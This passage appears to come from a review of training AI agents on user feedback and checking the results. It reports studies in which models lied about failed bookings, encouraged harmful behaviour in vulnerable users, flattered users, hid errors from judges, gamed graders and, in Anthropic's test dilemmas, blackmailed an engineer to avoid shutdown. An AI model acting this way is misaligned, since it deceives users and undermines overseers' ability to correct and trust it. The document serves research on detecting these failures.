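Corrections worked poorly alone, probably because many replies contain none, but they made learning from scores faster. The choice of hint mattered too. In a test with a larger model, training with randomly chosen hints took 16.1 sessions, no better than the 15.8 for scores alone. For a single user, though, training was no faster than using a memory tool that stores notes about the user's preferences and leaves the model unchanged.

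The simulated preferences were also simple. Any response of at least 100 tokens satisfied the teaching assistant, and warm phrases such as "well done!" satisfied the teacher. Real users' wishes are harder to satisfy and to detect. As the student example shows, users may also approve of things that other people, such as their teachers, would object to.

### What real conversations contain

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* that useful corrections are fairly common in real conversations. They used a language model to classify users' messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT.

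| Type of message | Share of all user messages |
|---|---|
| First request in a conversation | 27.07% |
| New request | 40.40% |
| Another try, with feedback | 26.51% |
| Another try, without feedback | 4.77% |
| Praise | 1.25% |

Users gave corrective feedback about 21 times as often as praise, so a developer who trained only on positive reactions would miss most of their feedback.

The researchers, most of them at Meta, had a model rewrite each unsatisfactory answer in line with the user's follow-up, and training treated the rewrite as better than the original. An AI judge compared the trained model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones, taking each user's history into account. The share of comparisons it won rose from 32.5% to 52.0%. When the model rewrote its answers without seeing the users' feedback, the share rose to 46.3%, so most of the improvement did not depend on what users had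 written.

Training on raw feedback, without a reward model to filter out poor rewrites, reduced the improvement from 23.4 percentage points to 2.5. One reason may be that some users' messages no longer matched the answers they followed. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, the researchers replaced its answers with new ones from a Llama model but kept the users' messages. A user who had complained that ChatGPT's answer lacked an example might therefore appear to be complaining about an answer that had one. Live training avoids this problem because users respond to the model being trained.

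In a further experiment on mathematics, simulated users gave the feedback, pointing out which step was wrong but not how to fix it. Average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%.

### Purchases and complaints

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, used real records from an agent that searches for and recommends products on JD.com, a Chinese shopping site. They trained a model on one kind of user reaction, then on another.

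They started with about 7,000 sessions that had ended in a purchase. The model ranked the available products, and its reward depended on where it placed the one the customer had bought, such as 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.29 for tenth. They then used about 8,200 replies in which customers had objected or added a requirement. As in OpenClaw-RL, a version of the model that could see the customer's reply guided the version that couldn't.

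| Training | Put the purchased product first | Resolved the customer's concern |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 54.7% |
| Purchases only | 41.1% | 56.8% |
| Replies only | 27.8% | 60.1% |
| Purchases, then replies | 42.1% | 60.2% |

Purchases mainly improved the ranking, while replies mainly improved the answers, which is good evidence that the two kinds of reaction contain different information. A coding agent could combine merged fixes with review comments in the same way.

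However, no customer used the new agent. An AI judge decided whether it had resolved each concern, and the ranking test rewarded agreement with past purchases. Customers may have bought some of those products because the old agent listed them first, so the new agent may partly be learning to copy the old one.

### One reaction per task

Group-relative training compares several attempts at the same task, but a user will normally see and judge only one. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li et al., November 2026) studies this problem with a new test called DEAL, in which an agent works through a long series of related tasks, such as analysing spreadsheets or checking results from research papers. The agent gets one attempt at each task, then one score and a short comment. A language model with a hidden rubric plays the user.

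The method saves a copy of the files before each task so that the agent can practise the task again after the user has moved on. The agent makes seven more attempts, each in a separate copy. The original model, from before this training, reads the first attempt and the user's feedback, writes a rubric and uses it to score the new attempts. The agent then learns from how those seven scores compare. The method leaves the user's score for the first attempt out of this comparison because the model tends to score more generously than the user, so including it would make the first attempt look worse than it was.

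The table shows the average change in the simulated user's scores, in points out of 100, compared with an agent that never learns.

| Method | Research tasks | Office tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Writes reusable instructions, no training | −1.07 | −6.50 |
| Retrieves past successes, no training | +2.49 | +0.92 |
| Trains on the one attempt the user scored | +5.63 | −0.44 |
| Trains on seven further attempts | +10.66 | +4.54 |

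Tan and colleagues also work out when extra attempts are worthwhile. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the best of seven attempts is on average 0.2 better than a single attempt. If the model picks the attempt it scores highest, that pick is certain to be better on average than a single attempt as long as every score is off by less than 0.1. An error that shifts all seven scores equally doesn't matter, because it doesn't change their ranking.

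The method still worked fairly well when half the feedback was missing. Even when feedback had an 80% chance of being misleading, the agent did better than one whose rubrics came from the task description alone. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from reading the first attempt and its results rather than from the user's opinion. Like best-of-n sampling, the method only suits work that the agent can repeat without side effects.

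Agents may do better or worse with real users than with simulated ones. In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained agents with simulated users in seven settings, including travel booking and guessing games. In a small check with real people, the agents sometimes did better than in the simulation because people volunteered helpful guidance. An agent trained only in simulation may therefore never learn to use such guidance.

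### When approval becomes the goal

Users' mistakes are more dangerous when they follow a pattern, because a model can learn the pattern during training. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed this by repeatedly training small language models on positive and negative ratings from simulated users.

In one experiment, users asked an agent to book tickets, but the booking tool returned errors that they couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the agent mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to carry on as if it had never tried. When the researchers had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the agent stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of their trips, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

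Another experiment involved a chatbot that people used like a therapist. Only 2% of the users would reward it for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else sensible advice. This strategy earns the most approval because it pleases the 2% without losing approval from the other users. Targeting so few people also makes the problem hard to notice, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no change.

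The researchers designed the simulated users to have these weaknesses, so the experiments show that a model can learn through training to find and exploit them, but not how common they are in real people. A model can mislead paid raters too, but it usually has no information about the individual rater, so it can't tailor its behaviour to them.

A few months later, ChatGPT had a milder problem. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025, and users soon noticed that the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered them and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

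The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and did not publish a test of the new reward alone, so the ratings are a likely but unproven cause.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, its other evaluations looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. The company followed the users' preference and later called this the wrong decision. Its A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so the test partly repeated the judgement that had gone into the reward and was a less independent check than the expert testers.

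OpenAI has since said it will block releases over problems like this even when the metrics look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

Meta has published a clearer measurement of what happens when a developer trains for approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether users of the Meta AI chatbot would respond to a message with a heart. They combined its score with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts each.

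| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Meta's model learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly while the user was still typing. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Composer's reward had led to too many questions and Meta's led to too few, so neither reward made the number of questions depend on what users needed.

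Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, so the 28% increase amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. It came with a 16% lower helpfulness score. Han and colleagues considered the version with the smaller weight a better balance.

Other developers have been more cautious. *PushGen* (2025), a system that writes phone notifications, does not use reinforcement learning on clicks for the time being, because a model trained to get more clicks might start inventing the celebrity names and specific numbers that attract them. Nie and colleagues mainly relied on trained annotators and used predicted user reactions only to help select training examples, because the reactions were too noisy.

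Long-term satisfaction would be a better goal, but it is harder to use. Han and colleagues found that users who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week. They also warn that slow signals such as retention are hard to predict from a single response. Retention is also an imperfect measure of benefit, because people may keep using a product that isn't good for them.

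### What silence means

Most users say nothing about most of what an agent does, and developers interpret this silence in very different ways.

| System | Users | How it treats silence |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Real | Ignoring a suggestion counts as rejecting it |
| Composer | Real | Leaving an edit in place counts as a good result |
| Meta AI's heart reactions | Real | No heart counts as a negative example |
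| JD.com's shopping agent | Real, from past records | Leaving without buying can count as rejection |
| OpenClaw-RL | Simulated | The agent gets no score until the user's next message |
| DEAL | Simulated | The user rates every task, except in one test |

How to interpret a user's lack of response depends on what a satisfied user would normally do. A programmer who wants a Tab suggestion will press the key, so ignoring it is a fairly clear rejection. A satisfied chatbot user usually leaves, but so does a customer who has decided to buy elsewhere or whose train has arrived. Zhang and colleagues planned to discard conversations that customers had abandoned, yet one of their examples treats a customer who neither replied nor bought anything as having rejected the recommendation completely. That interpretation was probably right, because the customer had asked for same-day delivery and the agent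 had offered products that would arrive the next day.

Missing feedback matters less when a developer only wants to compare two versions of an agent. If the developer assigns users at random, both versions get about the same proportion of busy people, and a difference in reactions probably reflects a difference between the versions. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. The score therefore predicted well which version would get more hearts, even though a missing heart is almost no evidence about a single message.

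When a developer keeps a coding agent's edit, the signal is ambiguous in a different way. The developer may have checked the export fix carefully or not looked at it. The editor could record whether they opened the changed file, and training could ignore edits that nobody had viewed. A fix still in place after the end of the month is also better evidence than one still in place after an hour, but Cursor would have trained well over a hundred new versions by then.

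### Who reacts

The people who react are an unrepresentative sample. In Meta's data, hearts were concentrated in personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which people treated the chatbot as a companion. Training on hearts changed the chatbot's tone for everyone, including people who only wanted a fact. The reward model was also poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised correct refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a refusal.

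In Coroiu and colleagues' robot study, the feedback that people volunteered matched how safe they felt, while prompted feedback hardly did. So limiting how much any one group can influence the reward is a better response than asking everyone for a reaction. Nie and colleagues capped each character's share of their conversations at 3%. Jin and colleagues got better results from 1,268 users with a few conversations each than from the same amount of data from ten heavy users.

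Neither measure helps people who are affected by an agent but never use it. The accounts department, for example, has no feedback button to press when the columns move. Its complaint reaches the developer by email, and someone has to connect it to the right fix and add it to the training data.

### Consent and privacy

A user who types "no, the other file" to correct an agent may not know that the message will help train a model. Cursor's account of training Composer doesn't mention whether users agreed to this. Consent matters more for agents than for chatbots because an agent's trajectory can include private code, passwords and other people's data, such as a shop's customer orders.

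Developers can remove some of this information. Before annotators see the conversations or training begins, Nie and colleagues use rules and models to filter out anything that could identify a person. Zhang and colleagues anonymised the JD.com records. But filters can miss identifying details, and anonymous data may still come from someone who would have refused to share it.

Sharing a model also makes training more effective, which gives developers a reason to pool data. In OpenClaw-RL, simulated users who shared a model got an agent that suited them after about 10 sessions, compared with 15 for those who didn't. But in a shared model, one person's corrections change how the agent treats everyone else, and a malicious user could reward bad behaviour.

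Tan and colleagues' approach is more private because they designed it for small models that users run themselves. The online shop could train its own copy of the agent on its repository without sending anything to another company. The shop would need enough computing power for seven extra attempts per task, and its copy would learn only from the shop's staff. If the shop preferred to contribute to a shared model, it could ask its developers for permission and replace the customers' orders with invented ones before the agent starts work.

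## Checking that approval means the work was done

If a developer trains an agent on people's judgements and then tests it by asking people whether it has improved, the test will repeat any mistake the raters made during training. For example, raters who never knew about the accounts software will approve a fix that rearranges the columns, both during training and in the test.

### Score, approval and success

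A trained agent has at least three results worth measuring. The reward model's score is the number that training increased. Approval is the share of attempts that people accept after reviewing them. Success is the share that do what was asked, including the parts nobody checked.

Training raises the score directly. Approval follows only if the reward model predicts people's judgements well, and success only if those judgements are right.

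| Score | Approval | Success | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Up | The agent does better work |
| Up | Flat | Flat | The agent exploits mistakes that only the reward model makes |
| Up | Up | Flat | The agent exploits mistakes that people make too |
| Up | Flat | Up | The agent does better work, but people don't recognise it |

A developer can usually find the second pattern by reading a few attempts. The third is harder to notice because the attempts look good to the developer too.

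Suppose an agent gets half of its fixes right before training and half right afterwards, and reviewers approve 80% of the right ones both times. If they approve 30% of the wrong ones before training and 48% afterwards, total approval rises from 55% to 64%, although the agent is no better. So the developer needs to measure how often reviewers approve wrong work, which requires a set of tasks with trustworthy answers.

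### Judging against the clock

The figures of 30% and 48% are close to those Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured for computer programs in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They compared people's verdicts with known answers before and after the model's training, on 250 questions for each of two tasks.

In the first task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The researchers trained one version with a reward model built for this task and another with one built from general chatbot preferences. In the second task, a model wrote programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each one. They could write their own tests and run the code.

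| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last row covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so it isn't distorted by one version attempting harder questions. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort.

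The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers, with made-up or selective evidence that people found more convincing. Their programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which tended to be simple. One wrong program passed all four of a student's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's.

The reward for programs was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise, with no model trained on people's judgements. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because students in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Its correlation with the students' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between the students themselves. Still, this part of the study is as much about training on an incomplete test suite as about human feedback.

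In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models only for correct answers and for programs that passed every test. On 160 of the questions, correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. People's acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than before. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the problem. The control also produced the table's fourth pattern. People were often unsure about correct answers because nothing in this reward encouraged good arguments.

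Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their detector was nearly perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but little better than guessing on their own model. For now, a detector of this kind can't replace checking the work.

### A failed replication

These results are now in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. They corrected the problems in one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They describe this as a failed replication in that setting, so the other two remain untested.

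Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say production systems have already done so. Carroll also worked on the earlier experiments in which chatbots learned to manipulate simulated users.

The bugs they describe concern the training, so the study's findings about people are still informative. People accepted more of the trained models' wrong outputs and didn't notice that their judgement had got worse. But the percentages are poor evidence of how often well-run RLHF produces such models, so developers should measure the problem in their own models rather than assume it is there.

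### Expert judges with more time

Wen and colleagues didn't vary their judges' skill or time. The passages were about 5,000 tokens long, or very roughly 3,700 words. In three minutes, a judge reading 238 words per minute could read about a fifth of a passage. Even before training, the judges were wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People who can read so little of the text are probably easier to persuade than a developer who knows the repository.

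The pay may also have encouraged overconfidence. When judging programs with full confidence, judges earned $9 for a correct verdict and $1 for a wrong one. They earned $2 for saying they were unsure, so a judge with no idea would earn more by guessing confidently, $5 on average. A code reviewer at a company can instead ask a question or refuse to approve the change.

An unhurried expert should therefore do better, but perhaps not well enough. The maintainers who accepted ineffective speed fixes from coding agents were experts in their own projects. Attention may also decline with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) compared earlier and later reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten contributions from coding agents, and found that approval rose and scrutiny declined. Some of the rise could be justified, if agents improved or reviewers learned which contributions were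 safe. Approval rates alone can't show whether it was, because they don't measure how many approved contributions were wrong.

### Judges who see only part of the work

Extra time doesn't help if the evidence is missing. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what RLHF rewards when the judge sees only part of what an agent did.

In the paper's main example, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs run calculations on Nvidia chips. The judge sees only a log. The agent can try to install CUDA with normal logging, try with error messages turned off, or stop after the driver.

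The driver is worth 1 point and CUDA another 10. A failed attempt at CUDA costs 5 points, and hiding the failure costs 1 more. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. If the agent hides a failure, the log mentions the driver and nothing else, exactly as if the agent had stopped. A judge who finds the two explanations equally likely will value such a log at

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 5 − 1) = −2

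| After installing the driver, the agent | True average reward | Average reward in the judge's eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA with normal logging | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA with errors turned off | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.0 | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5 |
| Stops | 1 | −2 |

Normal logging is the best choice, but hiding errors looks best to the judge, so training favours hiding them. A hidden failure scores higher than a visible one, so this requires no intention to deceive. With these rewards, hiding errors stops being an advantage only if the judge is more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure.

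A more suspicious judge can cause the opposite problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time and the judge is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. The agent should stop and earn 1 point. But the judge values stopping at −4.4 and an open attempt at −2.5. Training therefore favours an attempt that will probably fail, because it shows the judge that the agent has hidden nothing.

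Lang and colleagues call the first problem *deceptive inflation*, in which the judge overestimates the agent's work more than they would overestimate the best policy's. They call the second *overjustification*, in which the agent gives up real reward so that the judge won't underestimate its work. They prove that if the same events always produce the same log, and RLHF settles on a policy that looks best to the judge but isn't, that policy must show at least one of these problems relative to the best policy.

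The researchers then told the learning program exactly what the judge believed after seeing each log. With this information, the program learned the best policy in three of four test cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. The exception was the case in the table, where a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not error messages were on, so the judge's comparisons can't determine a separate reward for each setting. The judge was also simulated, and no developer knows a real reviewer's beliefs this precisely.

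Changing what the judge sees is more practical. For the export bug, the system that runs the agent can record every command, its result and every changed file, so that the judge doesn't depend on the agent's summary. If a full record takes too long to read, an expert could study it for a random sample of attempts. Lang and colleagues also suggest combining full evaluations with partial ones that take fewer resources.

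### Good behaviour in chat can fail to carry over to tools

A model that people trust in conversation may behave worse as an agent. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found this with its Claude 4 models. In fictional dilemmas where the models could use tools, they sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

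Nearly all of the data used to train the models to be helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary chat RLHF data without tools. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that this was enough for chat but not for agentic work. When they ran a smaller version of the training on a smaller model, the rate of harmful actions fell only slightly and soon levelled off, according to Anthropic's shorter account, *Teaching Claude why*.

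Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas. When a language model selected the examples, the rate of harmful actions fell from 22% to 15%. When they selected examples by their RLHF reward model's scores instead, the result was even worse. They believe the reward model was poorly calibrated for these situations. A developer who already has a reward model for chat therefore shouldn't assume that it can score an agent.

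But examples that also explained the reasons for the good behaviour cut the rate to about 3%. Conversations in which Claude advised a user about an ethical dilemma worked as well as a set of agentic dilemmas 28 times as large. In a separate experiment, adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to chat tasks helped a little, even though the model never needed the tools. So chat training can carry over to agentic work, but developers have to test whether it does.

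Other research found similar gaps:

- *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested six leading models in regulated fields. Models that refused a harmful request in text still attempted the forbidden tool call in some cases, including 219 in which their instructions stressed safety.
- Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, used mostly legitimate requests that needed care, such as freeing space on a full disk. All 19 open-weight models tested did poorly on safety, usually because they acted at the first opportunity instead of finding out more.

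Plaut then trained four of the models on agentic safety, and 84% of the improvement survived later training on helpfulness, but the safer versions were consistently less helpful. Training on both goals at once didn't produce a model that did well on both, although the data included good examples, such as gathering information and then offering the user a choice. Language models simulated the tools and scored the results, so it is unclear whether people would see the same trade-off.

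The setting of a test can also affect whether it reveals misbehaviour. For *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 80 tasks whose rewards they knew it could exploit. The model later appeared well behaved in tests with no clear grader but misbehaved in tests where doing so could earn a high score, so a set of friendly conversations would probably miss the problem. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently confirmed, in a simpler setting, that reward hacking in training can lead to wider misbehaviour.

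A perfect score on a known test is limited evidence of how a model will behave in new situations. Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the original test, but it also says that its audits can't yet rule out catastrophic actions by its models. In the summer of 2026, it searched for agentic failures in models from six developers, including its own, and described four types (Anthropic, 2026).

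### Giving judges better tools

Tools alone may not keep a judge from being misled. The students in Wen and colleagues' study could run the programs, but the tests they wrote resembled the easy ones that the model had learned to pass. DxHF, which splits chatbot responses into smaller claims, made judgments modestly more accurate.

AI reviewers can be good at finding faults in programs with a clear specification. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), six AI reviewers accepted only about 1% of defective programs. They rejected 10.6% of the programs labelled correct, or 16.0% when they also had to explain the verdict and propose a fix. These rates fell to 3.7% and 5.9% after the researchers corrected the labels, which means many of the apparent mistakes were errors in the benchmark.

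AI reviewers do much worse when the relevant knowledge is outside the text. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) studied files that tell coding agents how to work in a repository. Even the two AI reviewers that wrote substantial reviews found less than 4% of the problems people had flagged. In one case, an AI reviewer praised the folder structure even though the file mentioned a folder that didn't exist.

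### Asking smaller questions before the work starts

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps non-experts state what they want before an agent builds it. The system divides a request for a website into a tree of small decisions. For each one, the user chooses or ranks options, or answers "don't care" or "don't know". The system uses each answer to adjust the remaining questions, then writes a requirements document for the agent.

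The researchers tested this on 37 websites. A language model with a detailed description of the desired site played the user, and another judged what share of the requirements the final document met.

| Model writing the document | No questions | Ordinary conversation | Tree of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

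The paper's headline improvement of 54% is for Gemini and compares the tree with ordinary conversation, which did worse for that model than asking nothing. Compared with asking nothing, the tree improved the score by 19% for Gemini, 39% for GPT-5 and only 4% for Claude. The idea looks useful, but how much it helps depends heavily on the model.

Only one real person tried the system, on ten cases, using requirements the researchers supplied. The documents improved as that person answered more questions. This is encouraging, but someone who has to work out what they want may find the questions harder to answer.

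Zhou and colleagues also trained the model that asks the questions, using a reward that fell whenever the simulated user answered "don't care". The average score rose only from 0.527 to 0.536. Adding a reward from an evaluator who knew the desired result raised the score to 0.559. One weakness of the first reward is that the model could avoid "don't care" answers by asking only about things that everyone cares about.

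For the export bug, a few such questions could prevent the worst mistake. Does any other program read this spreadsheet? May the columns change? Should unpaid orders appear? A developer who answers "don't know" to the first question has a reason to call the accounts department before the agent edits anything.

### Whether people can tell that their feedback helped

After giving feedback, people also need to recognise whether the new version of the agent is better. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied this with 280 people who corrected an agent in a simple grid game. The agent had to collect coloured balls, some of them worth negative points, and avoid lava. After each of five rounds of corrections, the system proposed the ready-made policy that best matched them. The participants knew that the new policy was not always an improvement.

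One group saw no demonstration and got each new policy automatically. In that group, the new policy was better than the old one in 74% of cases on the board where the person had given feedback, but in only 65% when averaged over 18 boards. The other groups watched the old and new policies side by side and chose between them. Depending on the group, they saw the same board as before, a random board or the board on which the two policies' scores differed most.

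When the new policy was worse overall, people who had seen the same board made the right choice only 42.0% of the time, while those who had seen the board with the largest difference were right 72.7% of the time. The latter group also ended up with better agents, which scored 9.77 on average, compared with 8.11 for the group without demonstrations.

People were about equally satisfied with all three kinds of demonstration. They even rated the same board as most helpful for seeing how their feedback had changed the agent. So a developer can't choose a demonstration by asking which one people like.

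The researchers used the true scores to find the most revealing board, but a developer who had true scores for every task wouldn't need people's opinions. For a coding agent, a reasonable substitute is to run the old and new versions on many tasks and show people the tasks where the edits differ most. Rerunning only the export bug would mostly test whether the agent had learned to fix that bug.

### A test procedure for the coding agent

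The shop's developer could combine these methods as follows.

1. Define success before anyone sees an attempt. Ask the people who will use the result a few short questions, and turn their answers into checks. If nobody knows an answer, find someone who does.

2. Set aside about 300 past bugs with known solutions. Keep them out of training, and don't show their checks to the agent or the raters.

3. Test the checks by reviewing some passes and failures by hand. When *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) did this for a benchmark of computer tasks, it found no false passes, but two reviewers each found at least 35 successful attempts that the checks had rejected. In one, the agent had added a column in position D and the check looked only at column C.

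4. Run the agent from before training and the trained agent on the same bugs, in disposable copies of the repository. Record the reward model's score and whether each fix succeeded.

5. Ask people to judge a mixture of right and wrong fixes without telling them which version wrote each one or whether it passed. Start with the same kind of raters, time limit and interface as in training. Then give an expert the full record of some of the same attempts and as much time as they need. *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) proposes a further comparison, in which some reviewers see only the changed code, some see the agent's full record and others see evidence extracted from it.

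6. Compare how many wrong fixes people accepted from each version. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 48%, the developer needs about 110 wrong fixes from each version. If both versions fail on 40% of the bugs, that takes about 280 bugs. Judging those wrong fixes and an equal number of right ones would take nearly 150 hours at 20 minutes each. With only 50 wrong fixes from each version, the margin of error on the difference would be about 19 percentage points, so the test could miss even a rise this large.

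7. Test the agent's conduct separately. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) gives models the same requests with and without working tools, which shows whether a refusal in chat still holds when the model can act. Include some tasks where the agent can see how it will be scored. Also check whether it followed every stated requirement. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) reports that ordinary task rewards can reinforce violations even while the agent does more genuine work.

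8. Release the new version if success has risen, people accept no more wrong fixes than before and the agent commits no new violations. If only the reward model's score has risen, collect new judgements of the agent's current behaviour. If approval has risen without success, first change what the raters see or whom the developer asks.

9. At the end of the month, go back to a random sample of the fixes that people accepted and ask the accounts department whether the spreadsheets still work.

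## Why human factors have been left out

The results of a test like this depend on who the reviewers were, what they knew and how long they had. Researchers studying learning from human feedback often report little about these factors. Metz and colleagues complain that applications are narrow and disregard human factors, and that current methods rarely model a person's background or the situation in which they give feedback. Their formal description of feedback includes the person's state, such as their knowledge and exhaustion. But they surveyed papers to build a classification, not to count how many ignored human factors, so their criticism needs other evidence.

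### How far the charge is true

In *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2024) reviewed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024. Fewer than half had tested their algorithms with anyone other than the studies' own authors. Of those that had, 41% included non-experts, and none gave enough information about participants, such as their gender, ethnicity and education.

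The count behind "fewer than half" is close, with 22 studies listed as having outside participants and 23 as having none, and one 2023 paper listed in both groups. The figure for non-experts is more striking, since 41% of the 22 is nine studies, or one in five of the whole list. Eighteen entries give a number of participants, with a median of 19.

The survey leaves out work on language models, purely theoretical papers and anything published only as a preprint. So it mostly describes research on training methods for simulated robots and games, and doesn't cover projects like InstructGPT, which did hire people to give feedback. In 2026, Kharyal and colleagues, two of whom wrote the survey, still cited it as describing the current state of the field.

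*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) is the closest equivalent for language research. It audits 2,667 labelling tasks in 1,603 papers from 2018 to 2025. The papers frequently reported how annotators were recruited, how expert they were and how much they labelled, but often omitted their pay, training, language proficiency, personal background and how often they agreed with each other. Reporting has improved but remains uneven, and the gaps are worst in studies where people evaluate a model's output.

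The audit covers all kinds of labelling, not just RLHF, and researchers may have considered details that their papers leave out, but readers can't tell whether they did. If a paper reports that people preferred a new agent without saying who they were or how often they agreed with each other, readers can't judge whether other people would prefer it too.

One might expect robotics to do better, because a person who works beside a robot is hard to ignore. Coroiu and colleagues screened 199 records for their review and included 20. Their selection criteria were too narrow for this proportion to show how much of the field takes people seriously. They excluded work on general language or image processing, for example, and required studies to involve real participants and measure effects in both directions, from person to robot and from robot to person.

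The 20 studies were therefore chosen because they paid attention to people, which makes their gaps more significant. Ten were pilots with fewer than 25 participants and five were larger, but even the larger ones did not recruit people representative of the intended users. Five studies measured satisfaction and five measured mental workload. Only one measured trust, and only one measured perceived safety, although feedback did not always match perceived safety in the review's own virtual-reality experiment.

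Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues reviewed the field in 2023 in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* and found that some basic questions had hardly been studied. They knew of no study that had measured the effect of fatigue or distraction on feedback for reinforcement learning, and none that directly addressed how raters' motivation affects its quality. They also noted that many papers don't say who gave the feedback.

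The charge of "disregard" is mostly right, but it covers two different failings. About half of the preference-learning studies involved outside participants, but researchers rarely studied those participants or described them well enough for others to study them.

### Simulated teachers and the B-Pref benchmark

The best-documented reason for leaving out human factors is cost. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) cites cost as the reason for using synthetic feedback, and several other papers give much the same reason. A simulated teacher answers instantly, and another laboratory can reproduce its answers exactly.

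Collecting preferences is more of a burden than most kinds of labelling because the answers are hard to reuse. A set of labelled photographs can serve thousands of projects, but in preference learning people judge whatever the agent is currently doing, and a new algorithm will produce different behaviour. Comparing two algorithms on four tasks, with ten runs of each algorithm per task and 2,000 answers per run, would take 160,000 answers, or about 180 hours at four seconds each. A team would need to collect most of them again after changing an algorithm.

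Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) accepted in *B-Pref* that testing every algorithm on people was impractical, but they objected to simulating people as perfect. Their benchmark has one perfect simulated teacher and five others that each differ from it in one way.

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher total reward |
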